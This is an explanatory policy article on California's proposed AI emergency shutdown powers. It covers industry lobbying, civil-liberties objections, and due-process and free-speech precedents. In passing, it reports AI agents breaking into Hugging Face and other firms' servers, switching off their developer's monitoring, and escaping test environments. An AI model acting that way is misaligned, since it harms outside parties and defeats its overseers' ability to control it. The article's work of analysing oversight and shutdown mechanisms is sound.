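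OpenAI also presented the August request as part of a national strategy it calls "reverse federalism". *OpenAI закликає Каліфорнію посилити законопроект про безпеку штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026), written for a Ukrainian news site, reports the company's argument that, without substantial federal legislation, states could adopt compatible protections that might eventually form the basis of a national standard. Yet OpenAI's president helps fund a super PAC, a political committee that can spend unlimited sums, which is trying to override state AI laws, according to *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* (Stan, 2026). The president's donations are not the company's policy. The two efforts could also be compatible if the goal is a single national rulebook, since states could supply the text and Congress could then stop them from adding to it. California would then be unable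 to adopt stricter rules, as GovOps now proposes it should.

In September, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules based on what models can do. It wanted governments to agree on safety bars for "when and how development should slow or stop", and said meeting them should take priority over faster progress if the two conflicted. This position is close in principle to the GovOps proposal for standby authority to cap recursive self-improvement (RSI). But OpenAI was addressing Washington, and it is easier to agree that some limit should exist than to accept one set by California officials.

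### OpenAI's October recommendations

OpenAI sent its recommendations to Newsom on October 20, five days after Anthropic. It supported shutdown controls and auditors working inside companies, but not court orders to block risky models, according to Politico's account, which Stanciuc relays. The developer operates the shutdown controls, so without an order from a court or an official, nobody outside the company could make it use them. OpenAI's plan would work when a company recognizes a danger and wants to act, but it offers little when the company and its auditor disagree about whether the danger is real, which is one of the cases the emergency shutdown order is for.

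Judging from this, OpenAI may dislike the emergency shutdown order even more than Anthropic's court procedure, since the order gives a company less time to respond. But a company might oppose open-ended powers to block a release and still tolerate a power that officials could use only in an emergency. News searches found no comment from Lehane or OpenAI on the November report, though they may have missed one. OpenAI did respond that week to the state's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, but its defense of its own conduct is little evidence of what it thinks the law should be.

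### Cost, innovation, conflicting rules and delay

Searches also found no response to the report from TechNet or Chamber of Progress, two trade groups that lobby for technology companies. This may be partly because GovOps published recommendations, not a bill, and lobbyists usually have more to contest in a bill. Saxena reports that Newsom said on November 23 his administration had already drafted one, so the trade groups may soon have specific wording to oppose.

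CalMatters reported that business groups opposed SB 53 in 2025. Some of the industry's arguments then would also apply to the new proposals. Those arguments were about a different, milder bill, so they are not evidence of what anyone thinks of the proposals, but readers can still assess how sound they would be as objections.

Cost is a stronger objection now than it was then. Companies would have to pay for compulsory audits, the surcharge on the auditors' fees and tested containment plans, on top of the paperwork that SB 53 already requires. For a company just above SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million, a hypothetical yearly bill of $5 million would be 1 percent of revenue, which is a real expense but hardly a ruinous one. The objection would be stronger for a start-up with no revenue that the law covered because of its research spending, but a company that spends $1 billion a year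 on research, the level in Anthropic's framework, could presumably pay an auditor.

In his 2025 letter, Lehane emphasized the innovation and tax revenue that AI brings to California. Nick Maduros, the secretary of GovOps, answered this kind of argument when the report came out, saying that safety and innovation are "two sides of the same coin" (Governor of California). That is more a slogan than an answer, because the two can conflict. Safety work can help a business keep its customers' trust, and a company whose agents break into other firms will probably lose some of it. But engineers who spend a month preparing for an audit lose a month of building products. Maduros would have a better case if he admitted this tradeoff and argued that the incidents of 2026 justify it.

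Even Anthropic, which supported SB 53, worried about conflicting state rules. A company might have to meet different audit standards in California, New York, Illinois and Europe. GovOps would partly address this by having California consult national and international standards when writing its own. That would not fully address the concern in Lehane's 2025 letter, because a state can consult a European standard and still require a separate audit. A bill could go further by accepting an equivalent audit from elsewhere if the auditor was independent and had examined the same risks.

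Delays to new models may be the industry's most practical complaint. Continuous testing need not delay a release if auditors work alongside developers, but it could if a bill required an auditor's approval first and there were too few auditors. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on November 30 the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The pause makes it harder for the industry to argue that any delay is intolerable, though coverage of the announcement does not link it to the GovOps report. A company that pauses alone risks losing customers to competitors that don't, whereas a legal requirement would slow all the covered developers together. Anthropic can also end its pause at any time, and a pause on general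 release need not stop a company from running a new model internally, as OpenAI was doing when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

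## What is the civil-liberties objection to shutting a model down before court review?

On November 24, 2026, Rick Findlay objected to the emergency shutdown order in an article for Reclaim The Net, a news site that campaigns for online free speech and privacy. A company would have to comply with the order before a court reviewed it. If officials were wrong, the company and its customers would suffer the consequences until a judge reversed the order.

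Findlay correctly reports that a shutdown would come before court review. Findlay's view that this order is dangerous is open to debate, and the outlet that published it advocates for a cause. The article is good evidence of what critics fear, but the GovOps report is the authoritative source for what the state proposed.

GovOps treats the shutdown order as an exception. A company could contest an ordinary corrective-action order, which would require it to fix a safety problem, before the order took effect. For example, if an auditor found that a developer reviewed its agents' activity once a day and the state ordered hourly reviews, the developer could contest the order while continuing its daily reviews. If the developer received an emergency shutdown order, its model would already be offline while it contested the order.

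GovOps and its critics agree that a company should normally get a hearing first, but disagree about the exception. Officials who could either order a correction or shut a model down would have some reason to prefer the shutdown, because it works at once, and the same facts can seem to justify either. When agents can switch off a developer's monitoring, as OpenAI's could, an official might call that a fault to correct within a month or a loss of control that justifies a shutdown the same night. A bill could discourage shutdowns in such cases by requiring officials to explain in writing why a corrective order would be too slow.

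A shutdown would also affect the people who use the model to write, translate, study and run businesses. They would lose access without having done anything wrong, and they would depend on the developer to challenge the order in court. The developer might prefer a week offline to a long dispute with the state that regulates it, even if its customers wanted it to fight.

### Who would decide?

Findlay points out that GovOps says only that "the state" would issue the order, without naming an official or agency. The Governor of California used the same words in the November 18 press release, and Lost Coast Outpost referred to "state officials". This omission is less alarming in a set of recommendations than it would be in a bill, because legislators would have to specify who issues the order before anyone could use the power.

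None of the obvious candidates is ideal:

- The Office of Emergency Services already receives incident reports, so it would probably hear of a danger first, but it would need specialists who can judge whether a model is really out of control.
- GovOps handles the state's technology and purchasing, and might have to shut down a product that state agencies rely on.
- The attorney general has lawyers who could defend an order in court, but is also suing OpenAI. If Bonta ordered one of OpenAI's models offline during that case, the company would suspect a bargaining tactic.
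- The governor answers directly to voters, which makes it clear whom to blame for a bad decision but also invites political ones.

Legislators could require two of these offices to agree, which would make misuse harder at the price of some delay.

People outside civil-liberties groups also worry about who decides. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a trade blog post published on November 23 for corporate risk managers, raises three practical questions about such powers: what evidence would trigger a shutdown, who would have the authority to act, and whether anyone had tested the procedure. The Risk Containment Protocol has been tested, which answers the third question, but GovOps has answered the first two less completely.

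GovOps would limit the order to imminent catastrophic or loss-of-control threats that the developer cannot or will not address. SB 53 already defines catastrophic risk, but "loss of control" is harder to define. Under a loosely worded bill, any incident like the dozens in Bonta's complaint could be grounds for a shutdown. The requirement that the developer be unable or unwilling to address the threat would rule out cases in which it promptly regained control.

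That requirement helps only if officials apply it honestly, and they would be the first to judge whether they had met it. Lost Coast Outpost described the power as covering AI systems that officials "deem dangerous". The phrase omits the conditions GovOps attached, but it captures the critics' worry about the hours before a judge looks at the case. It would help if a bill set a more testable trigger, such as evidence that agents were active on computers outside the developer's control and that the developer had failed to stop them within a set number of hours.

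### Accounts, power supplies and documents

Findlay also reports that the measures against a dangerous model could include revoking user credentials and restricting accounts, which is consistent with the layered design of the Risk Containment Protocol. Agents also use credentials to get into other systems, as they did at Hugging Face. When a stolen password is canceled, its rightful owner loses only the time it takes to set a new one.

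Restricting a person's account is more sensitive. AI companies already close accounts that break their rules, but a customer who lost access at the state's request might never learn that officials were involved or know to challenge them. But closing one account does much less harm than taking a model away from everyone, and rejecting both measures would leave the state with few ways to stop someone using a model to plan an attack. A reasonable compromise would be to allow narrow restrictions but require the company to tell the customer that the state requested them, after a short delay if immediate notice would help an attacker.

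Findlay also reports a possible role for internet and electricity providers, which sounds more drastic. It makes some sense if a developer "cannot" stop its own model, since somebody else would then have to disconnect the computers. But a provider's role could range from giving the developer an emergency phone number to cutting off a building. The stated trigger would not let officials disconnect households for using a chatbot.

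Cutting off a whole data center would also be crude, because several companies often share one. A power cut aimed at one developer could take down a hospital's records or a shop's payments. It might not work quickly either, because large data centers usually have backup batteries and generators. Disconnecting the network would cut agents off from the outside world sooner, but it would do nothing about copies already running elsewhere. If legislators want utilities to take part, they should say what a utility could be required to do, who would pay for the damage to bystanders, and whether officials must go to the developer and its cloud host first.

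Findlay's last point is that the state could demand unredacted documents. SB 53 lets developers redact the safety documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It isn't unusual for a regulator to read the full versions, and an official who had seen only the redacted ones would struggle to judge whether a shutdown was necessary. Sharing the full versions would also help the company if the redacted passages showed that the danger was under control.

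The privacy risk depends on what the documents contain. A test report on a model may reveal little about anyone, but incident logs could include customers' conversations about medical questions or legal problems. A bill could give officials the technical records on demand and require a court's permission for identifiable conversations. The state would also have to protect whatever it collected, because a full description of a model's weaknesses would be valuable to the people most likely to misuse it.

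### Why the state wants to act first

The argument for an immediate order is that the harm could be over before a hearing begins. In a press release, the Governor of California cited dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. His office warned that, without authority to act when required, such incidents could become more frequent and people could even lose sight and control of how the technology develops. That loss of control would probably build over months, which leaves time for a court, but a single escape can be over in a weekend.

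A shutdown is also easier to undo than many of the harms it is meant to prevent. A developer can restart a model, but nobody can retrieve stolen medical records from everyone who has copied them. This favors acting first when the evidence is incomplete, provided that the shutdown is short. The argument is weaker when restoring service later would be too late, as it would be for a newspaper that needs to translate documents before an election or a clinic whose software stops working during surgery hours.

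Parag Amin, a lawyer, defended kill switches in comments to Newsweek on November 19 by comparing them to the fire extinguishers that businesses must keep. The comparison fits the Risk Containment Protocol, because an extinguisher's owner decides when to use it. The emergency shutdown order is more like a fire chief's power to clear a building. People accept that power largely because they can see smoke and evacuations are usually brief. The signs of danger from an AI model may instead be computer logs that the developer holds and interprets differently from the state.

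How quickly the state can shut a model down also depends on when officials learn of the incident. By Bonta's account, the Hugging Face attack lasted about 60 hours. GovOps's deadline for reporting most incidents is 48 hours, so a developer that noticed such an attack when it began could lawfully wait until 12 hours before it ended to report it. An order that takes effect immediately would then help much less than its supporters hope, unless an IVO working inside the company or a victim alerted officials earlier.

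### A disputed shutdown, hour by hour

Suppose an IVO reports that a developer's agents have entered other companies' servers. The developer says it has already contained the agents. Officials don't believe the developer, and the dispute goes to court.

| Hour | Event | If the shutdown comes first | If the court comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The IVO alerts the state | The model is running | The model is running |
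| 4 | Officials conclude that the developer cannot or will not stop the agents | The state orders the model offline | The state asks a judge for an order |
| 64 | As much time has passed since hour 4 as the whole Hugging Face attack took | The model has been offline for 60 hours | The model has been running for another 60 hours |
| 100 | The judge rules | The model has been offline for 96 hours | The model has been running for another 96 hours |

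Supporters of the order fear that, if the officials are right, the agents would have another 96 hours without it to steal data or spread to new machines. The developer, wrongly believing it had contained them, would have no reason to intervene. Critics such as Findlay fear that, if the developer is right, its customers would lose four days of service because of an official's mistake, and a favorable ruling at hour 100 would come too late for some of them. Anthropic's proposal to let the state ask a court for a pause would carry the risk that supporters of the order fear.

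The 96-hour wait is realistic for a hard case. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, took that long between submission and decision in *Iowa Environmental Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), a case unrelated to AI. Two environmental groups asked the court to suspend an emergency permit that let the Army detonate 68 drums of unstable explosive at an ammunition plant in Iowa. The Army had planned the detonations for November 20. The judges took up the request on November 19, and on November 23 they refused it and lifted a temporary hold on the permit. The hold had made the government wait even though it said the explosive was unsafe to move, whereas GovOps's proposal would make the company wait.

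A faster court would reduce both fears. If a judge ruled at hour 12, the model would spend only eight hours offline if the shutdown came before review, or eight more hours running if review came first. The order would still matter in a very fast attack, but customers would lose only an evening's service if an official made a mistake. Legislators could set a deadline for the first hearing and make the shutdown order expire if the state missed it. The judge would have less evidence at hour 12 than at hour 100, so the state would need to produce its evidence quickly and the developer would need to hand over its logs. A later hearing could correct a hasty first ruling.

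A deadline, whether eight hours or 96, would not satisfy someone who thinks the state should always need a judge's permission to stop a company from offering a lawful service. But most of the practical harm Findlay objects to comes from long shutdowns that turn out to be wrong, and legislators can limit that harm without giving up the state's power to shut a model down before court review.

### What the larger civil-liberties groups have said

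The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, commented on Newsom's executive order on September 18, the day he signed it. *EFF Statement on California Governor's Executive Order on AI* (Alajaji, Noble and colleagues, 2026) was more positive in tone than Findlay. It welcomed the order as a way for California to lead a "much-needed dialogue" about AI and acknowledged that ordinary Californians are anxious about the technology's risks.

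They had a reservation about priorities, writing that the most immediate concerns are not "sci-fi scenarios concerning rogue super-intelligence" but harms already happening, such as biased automated decisions about employment. The point is fair, since a shutdown power for frontier models would do little for a job applicant whom biased software had rejected. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face were real and were not superintelligent, and the incidents of 2026 give the state a present harm to address as well as a future one.

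In September, EFF was responding to Newsom's order, which only asked experts to consider a shutoff, as CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* explained. The idea of a shutdown order that binds a company until a court reviews it came two months later, so neither side can fairly cite EFF's statement as a judgment on it.

General news searches up to December 5 found no reaction to the November report from EFF or from five other groups that might be expected to care about it: the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), the libertarian Cato Institute, R Street, and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT). The searches did not use each group's name, so they could have missed a statement. The groups may also be waiting for a bill, which would have to specify who can order a shutdown and how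 soon a judge reviews it. Findlay's article is evidence that the objection exists, but it provides little evidence of how widely civil-liberties organizations share it.

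## Would US courts allow a shutdown order before a hearing?

US courts would probably allow a shutdown order before a hearing if legislators draft the power narrowly and give the developer a prompt hearing afterwards. For more than a century, the US Supreme Court has let officials act before a hearing when public safety is in immediate danger. An emergency shutdown order therefore wouldn't be unlawful just because it came before court review, which is Rick Findlay's objection. Free speech is a harder problem, because many AI models produce text and judges distrust orders that stop speech much more than orders that stop a business.

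A search up to December 5, 2026 found no published analysis by a lawyer of whether the order would survive in court. Charlie Bullock of LawAI praised GovOps's description of the power in a first reaction, but he did not make a constitutional argument. How the older cases apply to an AI model therefore has to be inferred, and a judge could weigh them differently.

### The test in Mathews v. Eldridge

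The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states to take liberty or property without "due process of law". This protects companies too. Due process normally requires notice and a hearing, though the full hearing can sometimes come afterward. Courts decide what is required using a test from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Eldridge received federal disability benefits. In 1972, a state agency reviewed reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, wrote to him that his disability seemed to have ended, and invited him to send more evidence. The government then stopped his payments. He could get a hearing before a judge only after that, so he sued to have it first.

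He lost. The justices told courts to weigh three factors:

- the private interest that the official action affects;
- the risk that the existing procedure will lead to a mistake, and how much extra safeguards would probably reduce that risk;
- the government's interest, including the cost and trouble of the extra safeguards.

Eldridge would get all his back payments if he won, and his benefits did not depend on financial need. The decision to end them was based mainly on doctors' written reports, so the U.S. Supreme Court thought live testimony would add little. Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, it had required a hearing before officials cut off welfare, because a family could lose the means to live while it waited.

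### How the factors apply to a model

A developer has a lot to lose from a shutdown. Customers may switch permanently to a competitor, and unlike Eldridge, the company could not count on getting its money back. But a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue can absorb losses more easily than a family on welfare, and a judge would probably expect it to get through a few days offline.

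The developer's customers would probably have no right to a hearing of their own. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the Supreme Court held that nursing-home residents had no right to a hearing on the government's decision to withdraw the home's certification, even though they would have to move, because the decision affected them only indirectly. By the same reasoning, a translator who relied on a model would depend on its developer to contest the order.

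The developer's best argument is the risk of a mistake. Officials would be interpreting computer logs, often incomplete ones, with none of the settled methods that doctors use to assess a bad back. But under the test, courts consider how much a prior hearing would improve on the officials' judgment and what burdens it would impose. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 of every 100 shutdown orders are mistaken, that a prior hearing would prevent six of those mistakes, and that each mistake costs $50 million. The hearings would save $300 million, but if each took 12 hours, they would prolong the 90 real emergencies by a total of 1,080 hours. They would do more harm than good if a real emergency caused more than about $280,000 of damage an hour. Judges don't make calculations like this, but the example shows why a high error rate alone does not guarantee a prior hearing.

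A simpler safeguard could prevent some of the same mistakes. Officials could call the developer, describe the evidence and give it an hour to answer. Eldridge had a chance to reply in writing before his payments stopped, and the Supreme Court counted that in the government's favor.

An outside check can partly substitute for a prior hearing. In *Gilbert v. Homar* (1997), a state university suspended a campus police officer without pay after his arrest on drug charges. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the purpose of a prior hearing was to assure reasonable grounds for the suspension, and that the arrest and the filing of charges had already done so. An IVO's finding that a developer had lost control of its agents might serve a similar purpose. The finding would carry less weight if the IVO answered to the officials who wanted the shutdown, so the auditors' independence from the state matters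 as well as their independence from the labs.

The state's interest would be strong in a real emergency. CalMatters reports that the recommendations followed cyberattacks by AI agents on governments, banks and private companies. But if officials had known of a danger for three weeks, they would find it much harder to justify not holding a hearing first.

### Spoiled food and dangerous mines

The classic emergency case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *North American Storage Co. v. Chicago*, decided in 1908. A Chicago ordinance required warehouses to keep food wholesome and let inspectors destroy food that was not. Inspectors demanded 47 barrels of poultry they considered putrid. The warehouse company refused and argued that it should have a hearing first, since frozen poultry could not harm anyone in storage.

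The company lost. According to LSU Law's *The Classic Case of Destruction of Bad Food without a Hearing*, the decision lets a state seize and destroy unwholesome food without notice, and the owner may sue afterwards. The inspectors' opinion would not bind the court in that suit. A shutdown is milder than destroying food in one respect, because the developer can restart the model. But the owner's right to sue for damages was an important part of what the court approved in 1908, and officials today have broad immunity from such suits. A bill that offered compensation for mistaken shutdowns would come closer to the 1908 terms.

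A closer precedent involves coal mines. In 1972 a dam holding back mine waste collapsed near Buffalo Creek, West Virginia, killing 124 people (by a congressional committee's count) and leaving 4,000 homeless. Congress later required the secretary of the interior to halt all or part of a surface mine at once if an inspection found a violation that put the public in immediate danger or threatened significant, imminent environmental harm. For less serious violations, the secretary first had to give the operator a reasonable time to fix the problem. GovOps makes much the same distinction between emergency shutdowns and ordinary corrective orders.

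Mining companies challenged the law, and a federal trial judge blocked the immediate orders. He found the criteria too subjective, noting that one company had suffered significant losses from three orders that reviewers later overturned. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed him in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981). It treated the three reversals as evidence that the review procedure worked, though it added that a pattern of abuse might be a different case. The Court considered whether the procedure could be fair, not whether inspectors had been right each time. A developer that challenged a California shutdown law before anyone had used it would face the same difficulty.

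The U.S. Supreme Court relied on safeguards in the mining law. The law defined imminent danger as a condition that could reasonably be expected to cause substantial physical harm before anyone could fix it. The test was whether a "rational person" would accept exposure to the danger in the meantime. An operator could ask for temporary relief and was entitled to an answer within five days. The trial judge had wanted a 24-hour limit, but the Supreme Court saw no evidence that five days was unreasonable.

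GovOps's condition that the developer "cannot or will not" address an imminent threat would presumably help the state, because a judge can check whether it is met. "Loss of control" would need a definition as concrete as the mining law's. Mine inspectors were also judging physical dangers that engineers understood well, such as a weak dam. If experts disagreed about whether a model's behavior was dangerous at all, a court might expect more evidence before the shutdown or a faster hearing after it.

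A developer might also argue that a shutdown took its property and that the state must pay for it. The mining companies made that argument too, and the U.S. Supreme Court said such claims depend on the facts: the economic impact, the owner's reasonable expectations as an investor and the character of the government's action. A few days offline would probably not amount to a taking. An indefinite ban on a model that had cost billions of dollars to train would give the developer a stronger case, but a developer that won would normally receive compensation, and the court would not necessarily lift the ban.

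### How long the hearing can wait

Officials who act before a hearing can still violate due process if they review the action too slowly. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court considered New York's 15-day suspension of a harness-racing trainer whose horse had tested positive for a drug. The justices accepted the suspension without a prior hearing, but they ruled for the trainer because the state had not assured him a timely hearing afterwards. State law set no deadline for holding that hearing and gave the racing board up to 30 days after it to decide.

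A horse trainer could easily serve a whole suspension before the state had to prove its case. The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that once a suspension has begun, the state has "little or no" interest in an appreciable delay of the full hearing. That reasoning applies strongly to AI, because even a week-long shutdown might be commercially disastrous. If a bill gave the state 15 days to defend an order, the developer could lose its customers before the hearing, and winning would then do it little good.

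The state may have a better reason for delay than New York did, because investigators may need days to find every computer an agent has reached, while a drug test is finished when the laboratory reports. A judge could decide within a day or two whether officials had good grounds to act, then examine the full evidence later.

### California's existing emergency rules

California already has a procedure for urgent administrative decisions, starting at section 11460.10 of the Government Code. An agency can use it when an immediate danger to public health, safety or welfare requires immediate action. The agency may do only what is necessary to prevent the danger, and it must briefly explain its factual and legal reasons. If practicable, it must hear the affected person first, which it can do by telephone.

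| | Federal mining law in *Hodel* | California's emergency procedure | GovOps's shutdown order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Immediate danger to the public, or significant and imminent environmental harm | Immediate danger to public health, safety or welfare | Imminent catastrophic or loss-of-control threat that the developer cannot or will not address |
| First review | The secretary answers a request for relief within 5 days | A court hears the case within 15 days of receiving the agency its copy of the petition | A court reviews the order; a bill would have to set the deadline |
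| Duration | 30 days, unless officials hold a public hearing at or near the mine | Temporary; the agency must begin a fuller proceeding within 10 days | Until a court has reviewed the order |

The 15 days in California's procedure start on the day the developer serves its petition on the agency. A court can then suspend the order if the agency's findings lack substantial evidence.

These rules would not let an agency shut down a model today. An agency must first adopt a regulation defining the emergencies in which it will use the procedure. It would also need legal authority over AI models, which GovOps wants the legislature to grant. The rules do not apply to emergency orders that another statute expressly authorizes, so legislators could write a separate procedure for AI. They would be wise to keep the telephone hearing and shorten the 15 days, the full length of the racing trainer's suspension.

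### Would a shutdown restrict speech?

When the U.S. Supreme Court approved holding hearings for mine operators after the fact, it quoted an older decision that had allowed later hearings "where only property rights are concerned". A developer would argue that a shutdown affects more than property, because its model writes essays and answers questions, and the First Amendment protects people's right to receive information as well as to speak. The developer would call the order a prior restraint, which forbids speech in advance instead of punishing unlawful speech afterwards. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional and require the government to justify them.

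*Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) shows how demanding the procedure can be. Maryland required cinemas to submit films to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman showed a film without doing so, and the state convicted him, although it conceded that the board would have approved it. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction and required three safeguards for such systems. The censor must go to court and prove that the law does not protect the film. Any restraint before the court rules must be brief and preserve the status quo. The court must also reach a prompt final decision. As a possible model, the justices pointed to a New York procedure for allegedly obscene books, which provided a trial one day after the two sides had set out their positions and a decision within two days of the trial's end.

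If *Freedman* applied to an emergency shutdown order, the state would have to bring the case quickly and carry the burden of proof, rather than take a model offline and wait for the developer to sue. Even then, the state might struggle to defend the order, because a shutdown changes the status quo by stopping a service that people already use.

The state would answer that it is regulating dangerous conduct. It could cite *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), in which New York officials sought to close an adult bookstore where an investigator had seen prostitution. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not bar the closure, because the prostitution had nothing to do with selling books and the owner could sell them elsewhere. An agent that breaks into a hospital's servers is likewise engaging in dangerous conduct, regardless of what its developer's other products write. But the New York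 officials had gone to court to close the store, so the case helps California argue that the order regulates conduct but is less relevant to whether officials can act before a judge does.

Whether a court would allow the order may depend on the danger. The cyberattacks and thefts in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk fit the conduct argument well. Expert-level help with a weapon fits it less well, because a model might give that help entirely in words. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the definition excludes information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in substantially similar form, so officials who relied on it could not treat a model as a catastrophic risk for repeating published information. Shutting down a model that explained something new and deadly would still raise the speech question, though the state would have a very strong reason to do it.

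Officials' motives would matter too. Governor Newsom asked his advisers how to shut down dangerous models "before causing more harm", an aim unrelated to anyone's opinions. If officials instead ordered a shutdown because a chatbot had criticized the governor, calling it a safety measure would not make the order lawful.

Courts have not settled whether a model's output is protected speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. A developer challenging a shutdown order could still invoke its users' right to receive information, or argue that its own choices about how the model should respond are protected speech.

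A pending California case raises a different First Amendment issue. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, challenged a state law that requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train generative AI systems, arguing among other things that the law unconstitutionally compels speech. According to Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator*, Judge Jesus Bernal refused on March 5, 2026 to block the law while the case continued because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win, but he did not decide that the law was constitutional. On appeal, the state has asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, to uphold the refusal, citing "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

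The xAI case concerns what a company must disclose, so even a clear ruling would not settle whether the state can shut down a model. The case does show that AI companies will challenge California's rules under the First Amendment, and that such a challenge does not automatically suspend the rules. A developer under a shutdown order would probably ask for a temporary restraining order, a short-term court order that suspends a government action until a fuller hearing. The developer would normally have to show that it was likely to win and would suffer irreparable harm. If the judge saw the shutdown as a prior restraint, the state would have to justify it, so much of the early argument would be about whether it was one.

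### The federal order against Anthropic

In June 2026, the federal government ordered an immediate restriction on foreign access to two of Anthropic's AI models. Rozen names no statute but reports that the administration cited national security. The Commerce Department later lifted the order, which suggests, but doesn't establish, that it was based on the export controls the department administers.

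If so, the order only weakly supports California's proposal. Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the usual federal rules on administrative hearings and judicial review, and judges tend to defer to the president on national security. California has no comparable power over foreign trade. The June order also restricted only foreign access, whereas an emergency shutdown order could take a model away from everyone. The episode is better evidence that a developer can restrict a model quickly when the government tells it to. Whether a federal law could override California's power is a separate question of preemption.

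### The choices that would probably decide a case

A bill should name the official who can issue the order, partly so that the developer knows whom to sue. The Constitution generally prevents a company from suing a state in federal court, but under *Ex parte Young* (1908) the company can ask a federal judge to stop a state official from enforcing an unconstitutional law. A named official would also have to sign the reasons for the shutdown, which would give the judge a specific explanation to review.

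The standard of evidence could rise over time. Officials might need only reasonable grounds to order a shutdown on the first night, when they know least, but clear and convincing evidence to keep the model offline after a hearing. Requiring strong evidence from the start could prevent officials from acting before the damage was done, but keeping the standard low throughout would make mistaken shutdowns more likely to last.

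The bill should probably require a hearing within days. *Hodel* suggests that a hearing within five days can be enough when only property is at stake, but an order that also restricts speech would be safer with one within 48 or 72 hours. To satisfy *Freedman*, the bill should require the state to file the case. Otherwise a small developer that could not afford to sue might stay offline indefinitely.

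An expiry date would protect the developer if the court or the state was slow. The mining law's 30-day limit is a precedent, but 30 days is a long time to withdraw an AI service. Legislators could choose seven days instead, and officials would have to persuade a judge to extend the order if they still saw a danger on the seventh day.

The scope of the order may matter most for the speech claim. The mining law let officials halt part of a mine, and California's emergency procedure limits an agency to what is necessary. If agents were attacking outside computers, an order could disconnect the agents and leave the developer's translation service running. Officials who wanted the whole model offline would have to explain why that would not be enough, for instance because the developer could no longer tell which of its systems the agents controlled.

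## How soon could the recommendations become law, and could Washington block them?

An emergency shutdown power could take effect in California early in 2027, but only if two-thirds of each house of the legislature voted for it. A bill that passed by a simple majority in the regular session would take effect on January 1, 2028. Legislators introduced the first bills on December 7, 2026, the day the new session opened. Congress could override a California law by passing a federal one, but it has not done so. President Donald Trump cannot override a state law by executive order alone.

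### What did Newsom ask for?

Newsom spoke at the Sacramento Press Club on November 23. Saxena reported that he wanted legislators to pass his administration's draft legislation within 30 days, before he leaves office. Legislators were not due back until December 7, so they would have had about two weeks to pass it by December 23.

Newsom described a special session more as a hope than a deadline, saying, "I would love to do it. But I need a partner," according to Focal News' *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety* (2026). A California governor can call a special session alone but cannot make legislators pass anything in it. Focal News, a small San Francisco site, reported on November 26 that legislative leaders had not publicly committed to one. Newsom also had little influence left. CalMatters' *Why a signature Newsom power move flopped* (2026) reported that in the last days of the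 previous session, he failed to get a deal reducing what utilities must pay when their equipment starts wildfires.

By December 1, Newsom was less ambitious. Wolffe (2026), in *With Becerra in the wings*, reported for CalMatters that Newsom thought AI laws could pass in the next few months, and that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra was now more likely to be the one to call a special session. Newsom planned to issue an executive order the following week so that state agencies could start preparing for laws that had not yet passed.

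Newsom also made the shutdown proposal sound milder than it is. *Gavin Newsom Wants an Emergency Brake on AI. Here's His Plan* (McCormick, 2026) quotes him as saying of a kill switch that "no one can find it" and describing his own plan as an "emergency brake" that could throttle a system and slow it down. That description fits the Risk Containment Protocol, which includes partial measures, but understates the emergency shutdown order, which could take a whole model offline and which his own office calls a kill switch.

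Newsom's expected run for president in 2028 may have influenced how he presented the plan. Lost Coast Outpost mentioned it when reporting that he had promoted the recommendations in Washington, and Politico made a similar connection. Neither gives direct evidence of his motives, and the November 16 deadline in his September order is a simpler explanation for the timing. His ambitions explain the trip to Washington and the attacks on Trump better than they explain the recommendations, which GovOps wrote after consulting four outside experts. His ambitions do, however, give him a reason to want a law he can sign himself.

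### What has Becerra promised?

Becerra, a Democrat, takes office on January 4, 2027. In a statement that the Governor of California published on November 19, Becerra promised to work with the legislature to put "real shutdown authority" into law, along with standards, independent verification and full incident reporting. He said California had the country's first frontier AI safety law, but not yet the strongest.

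Becerra promised "real shutdown authority" but did not say whether officials should be able to act before a judge rules, which is the main dispute. Anthropic's proposal, which would let the attorney general ask a court to stop a model, would arguably fit his promise too. He also didn't mention a cap on recursive self-improvement (RSI), though he said he would "calibrate further" where the evidence warranted it.

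AVERI asked Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers. *Newsom*, a web page addressed to the governor by the grassroots campaign AI Special Session, also calls for a special session and urges legislators to cap automated AI research immediately. GovOps had advised against an immediate cap. Becerra's view of a special session is unknown, as his spokesperson did not immediately respond to CalMatters' request for comment on December 1.

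News searches up to December 8 found no sign that Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, or Republican leaders in Sacramento had responded to the report.

### The bills introduced on December 7

California senators introduced the first bills as soon as the rules allowed. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package that would impose a moratorium on self-improving AI, strengthen human oversight, create safety standards and ensure there are emergency shutdown plans for unsafe AI.

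Legislators could require every developer to have a tested shutdown plan, as GovOps proposed in the Risk Containment Protocol, without giving the state the power to order anyone to use it. KTVU's description fits a proposal with or without that power, so it does not establish that legislators have introduced the emergency shutdown order that critics object to.

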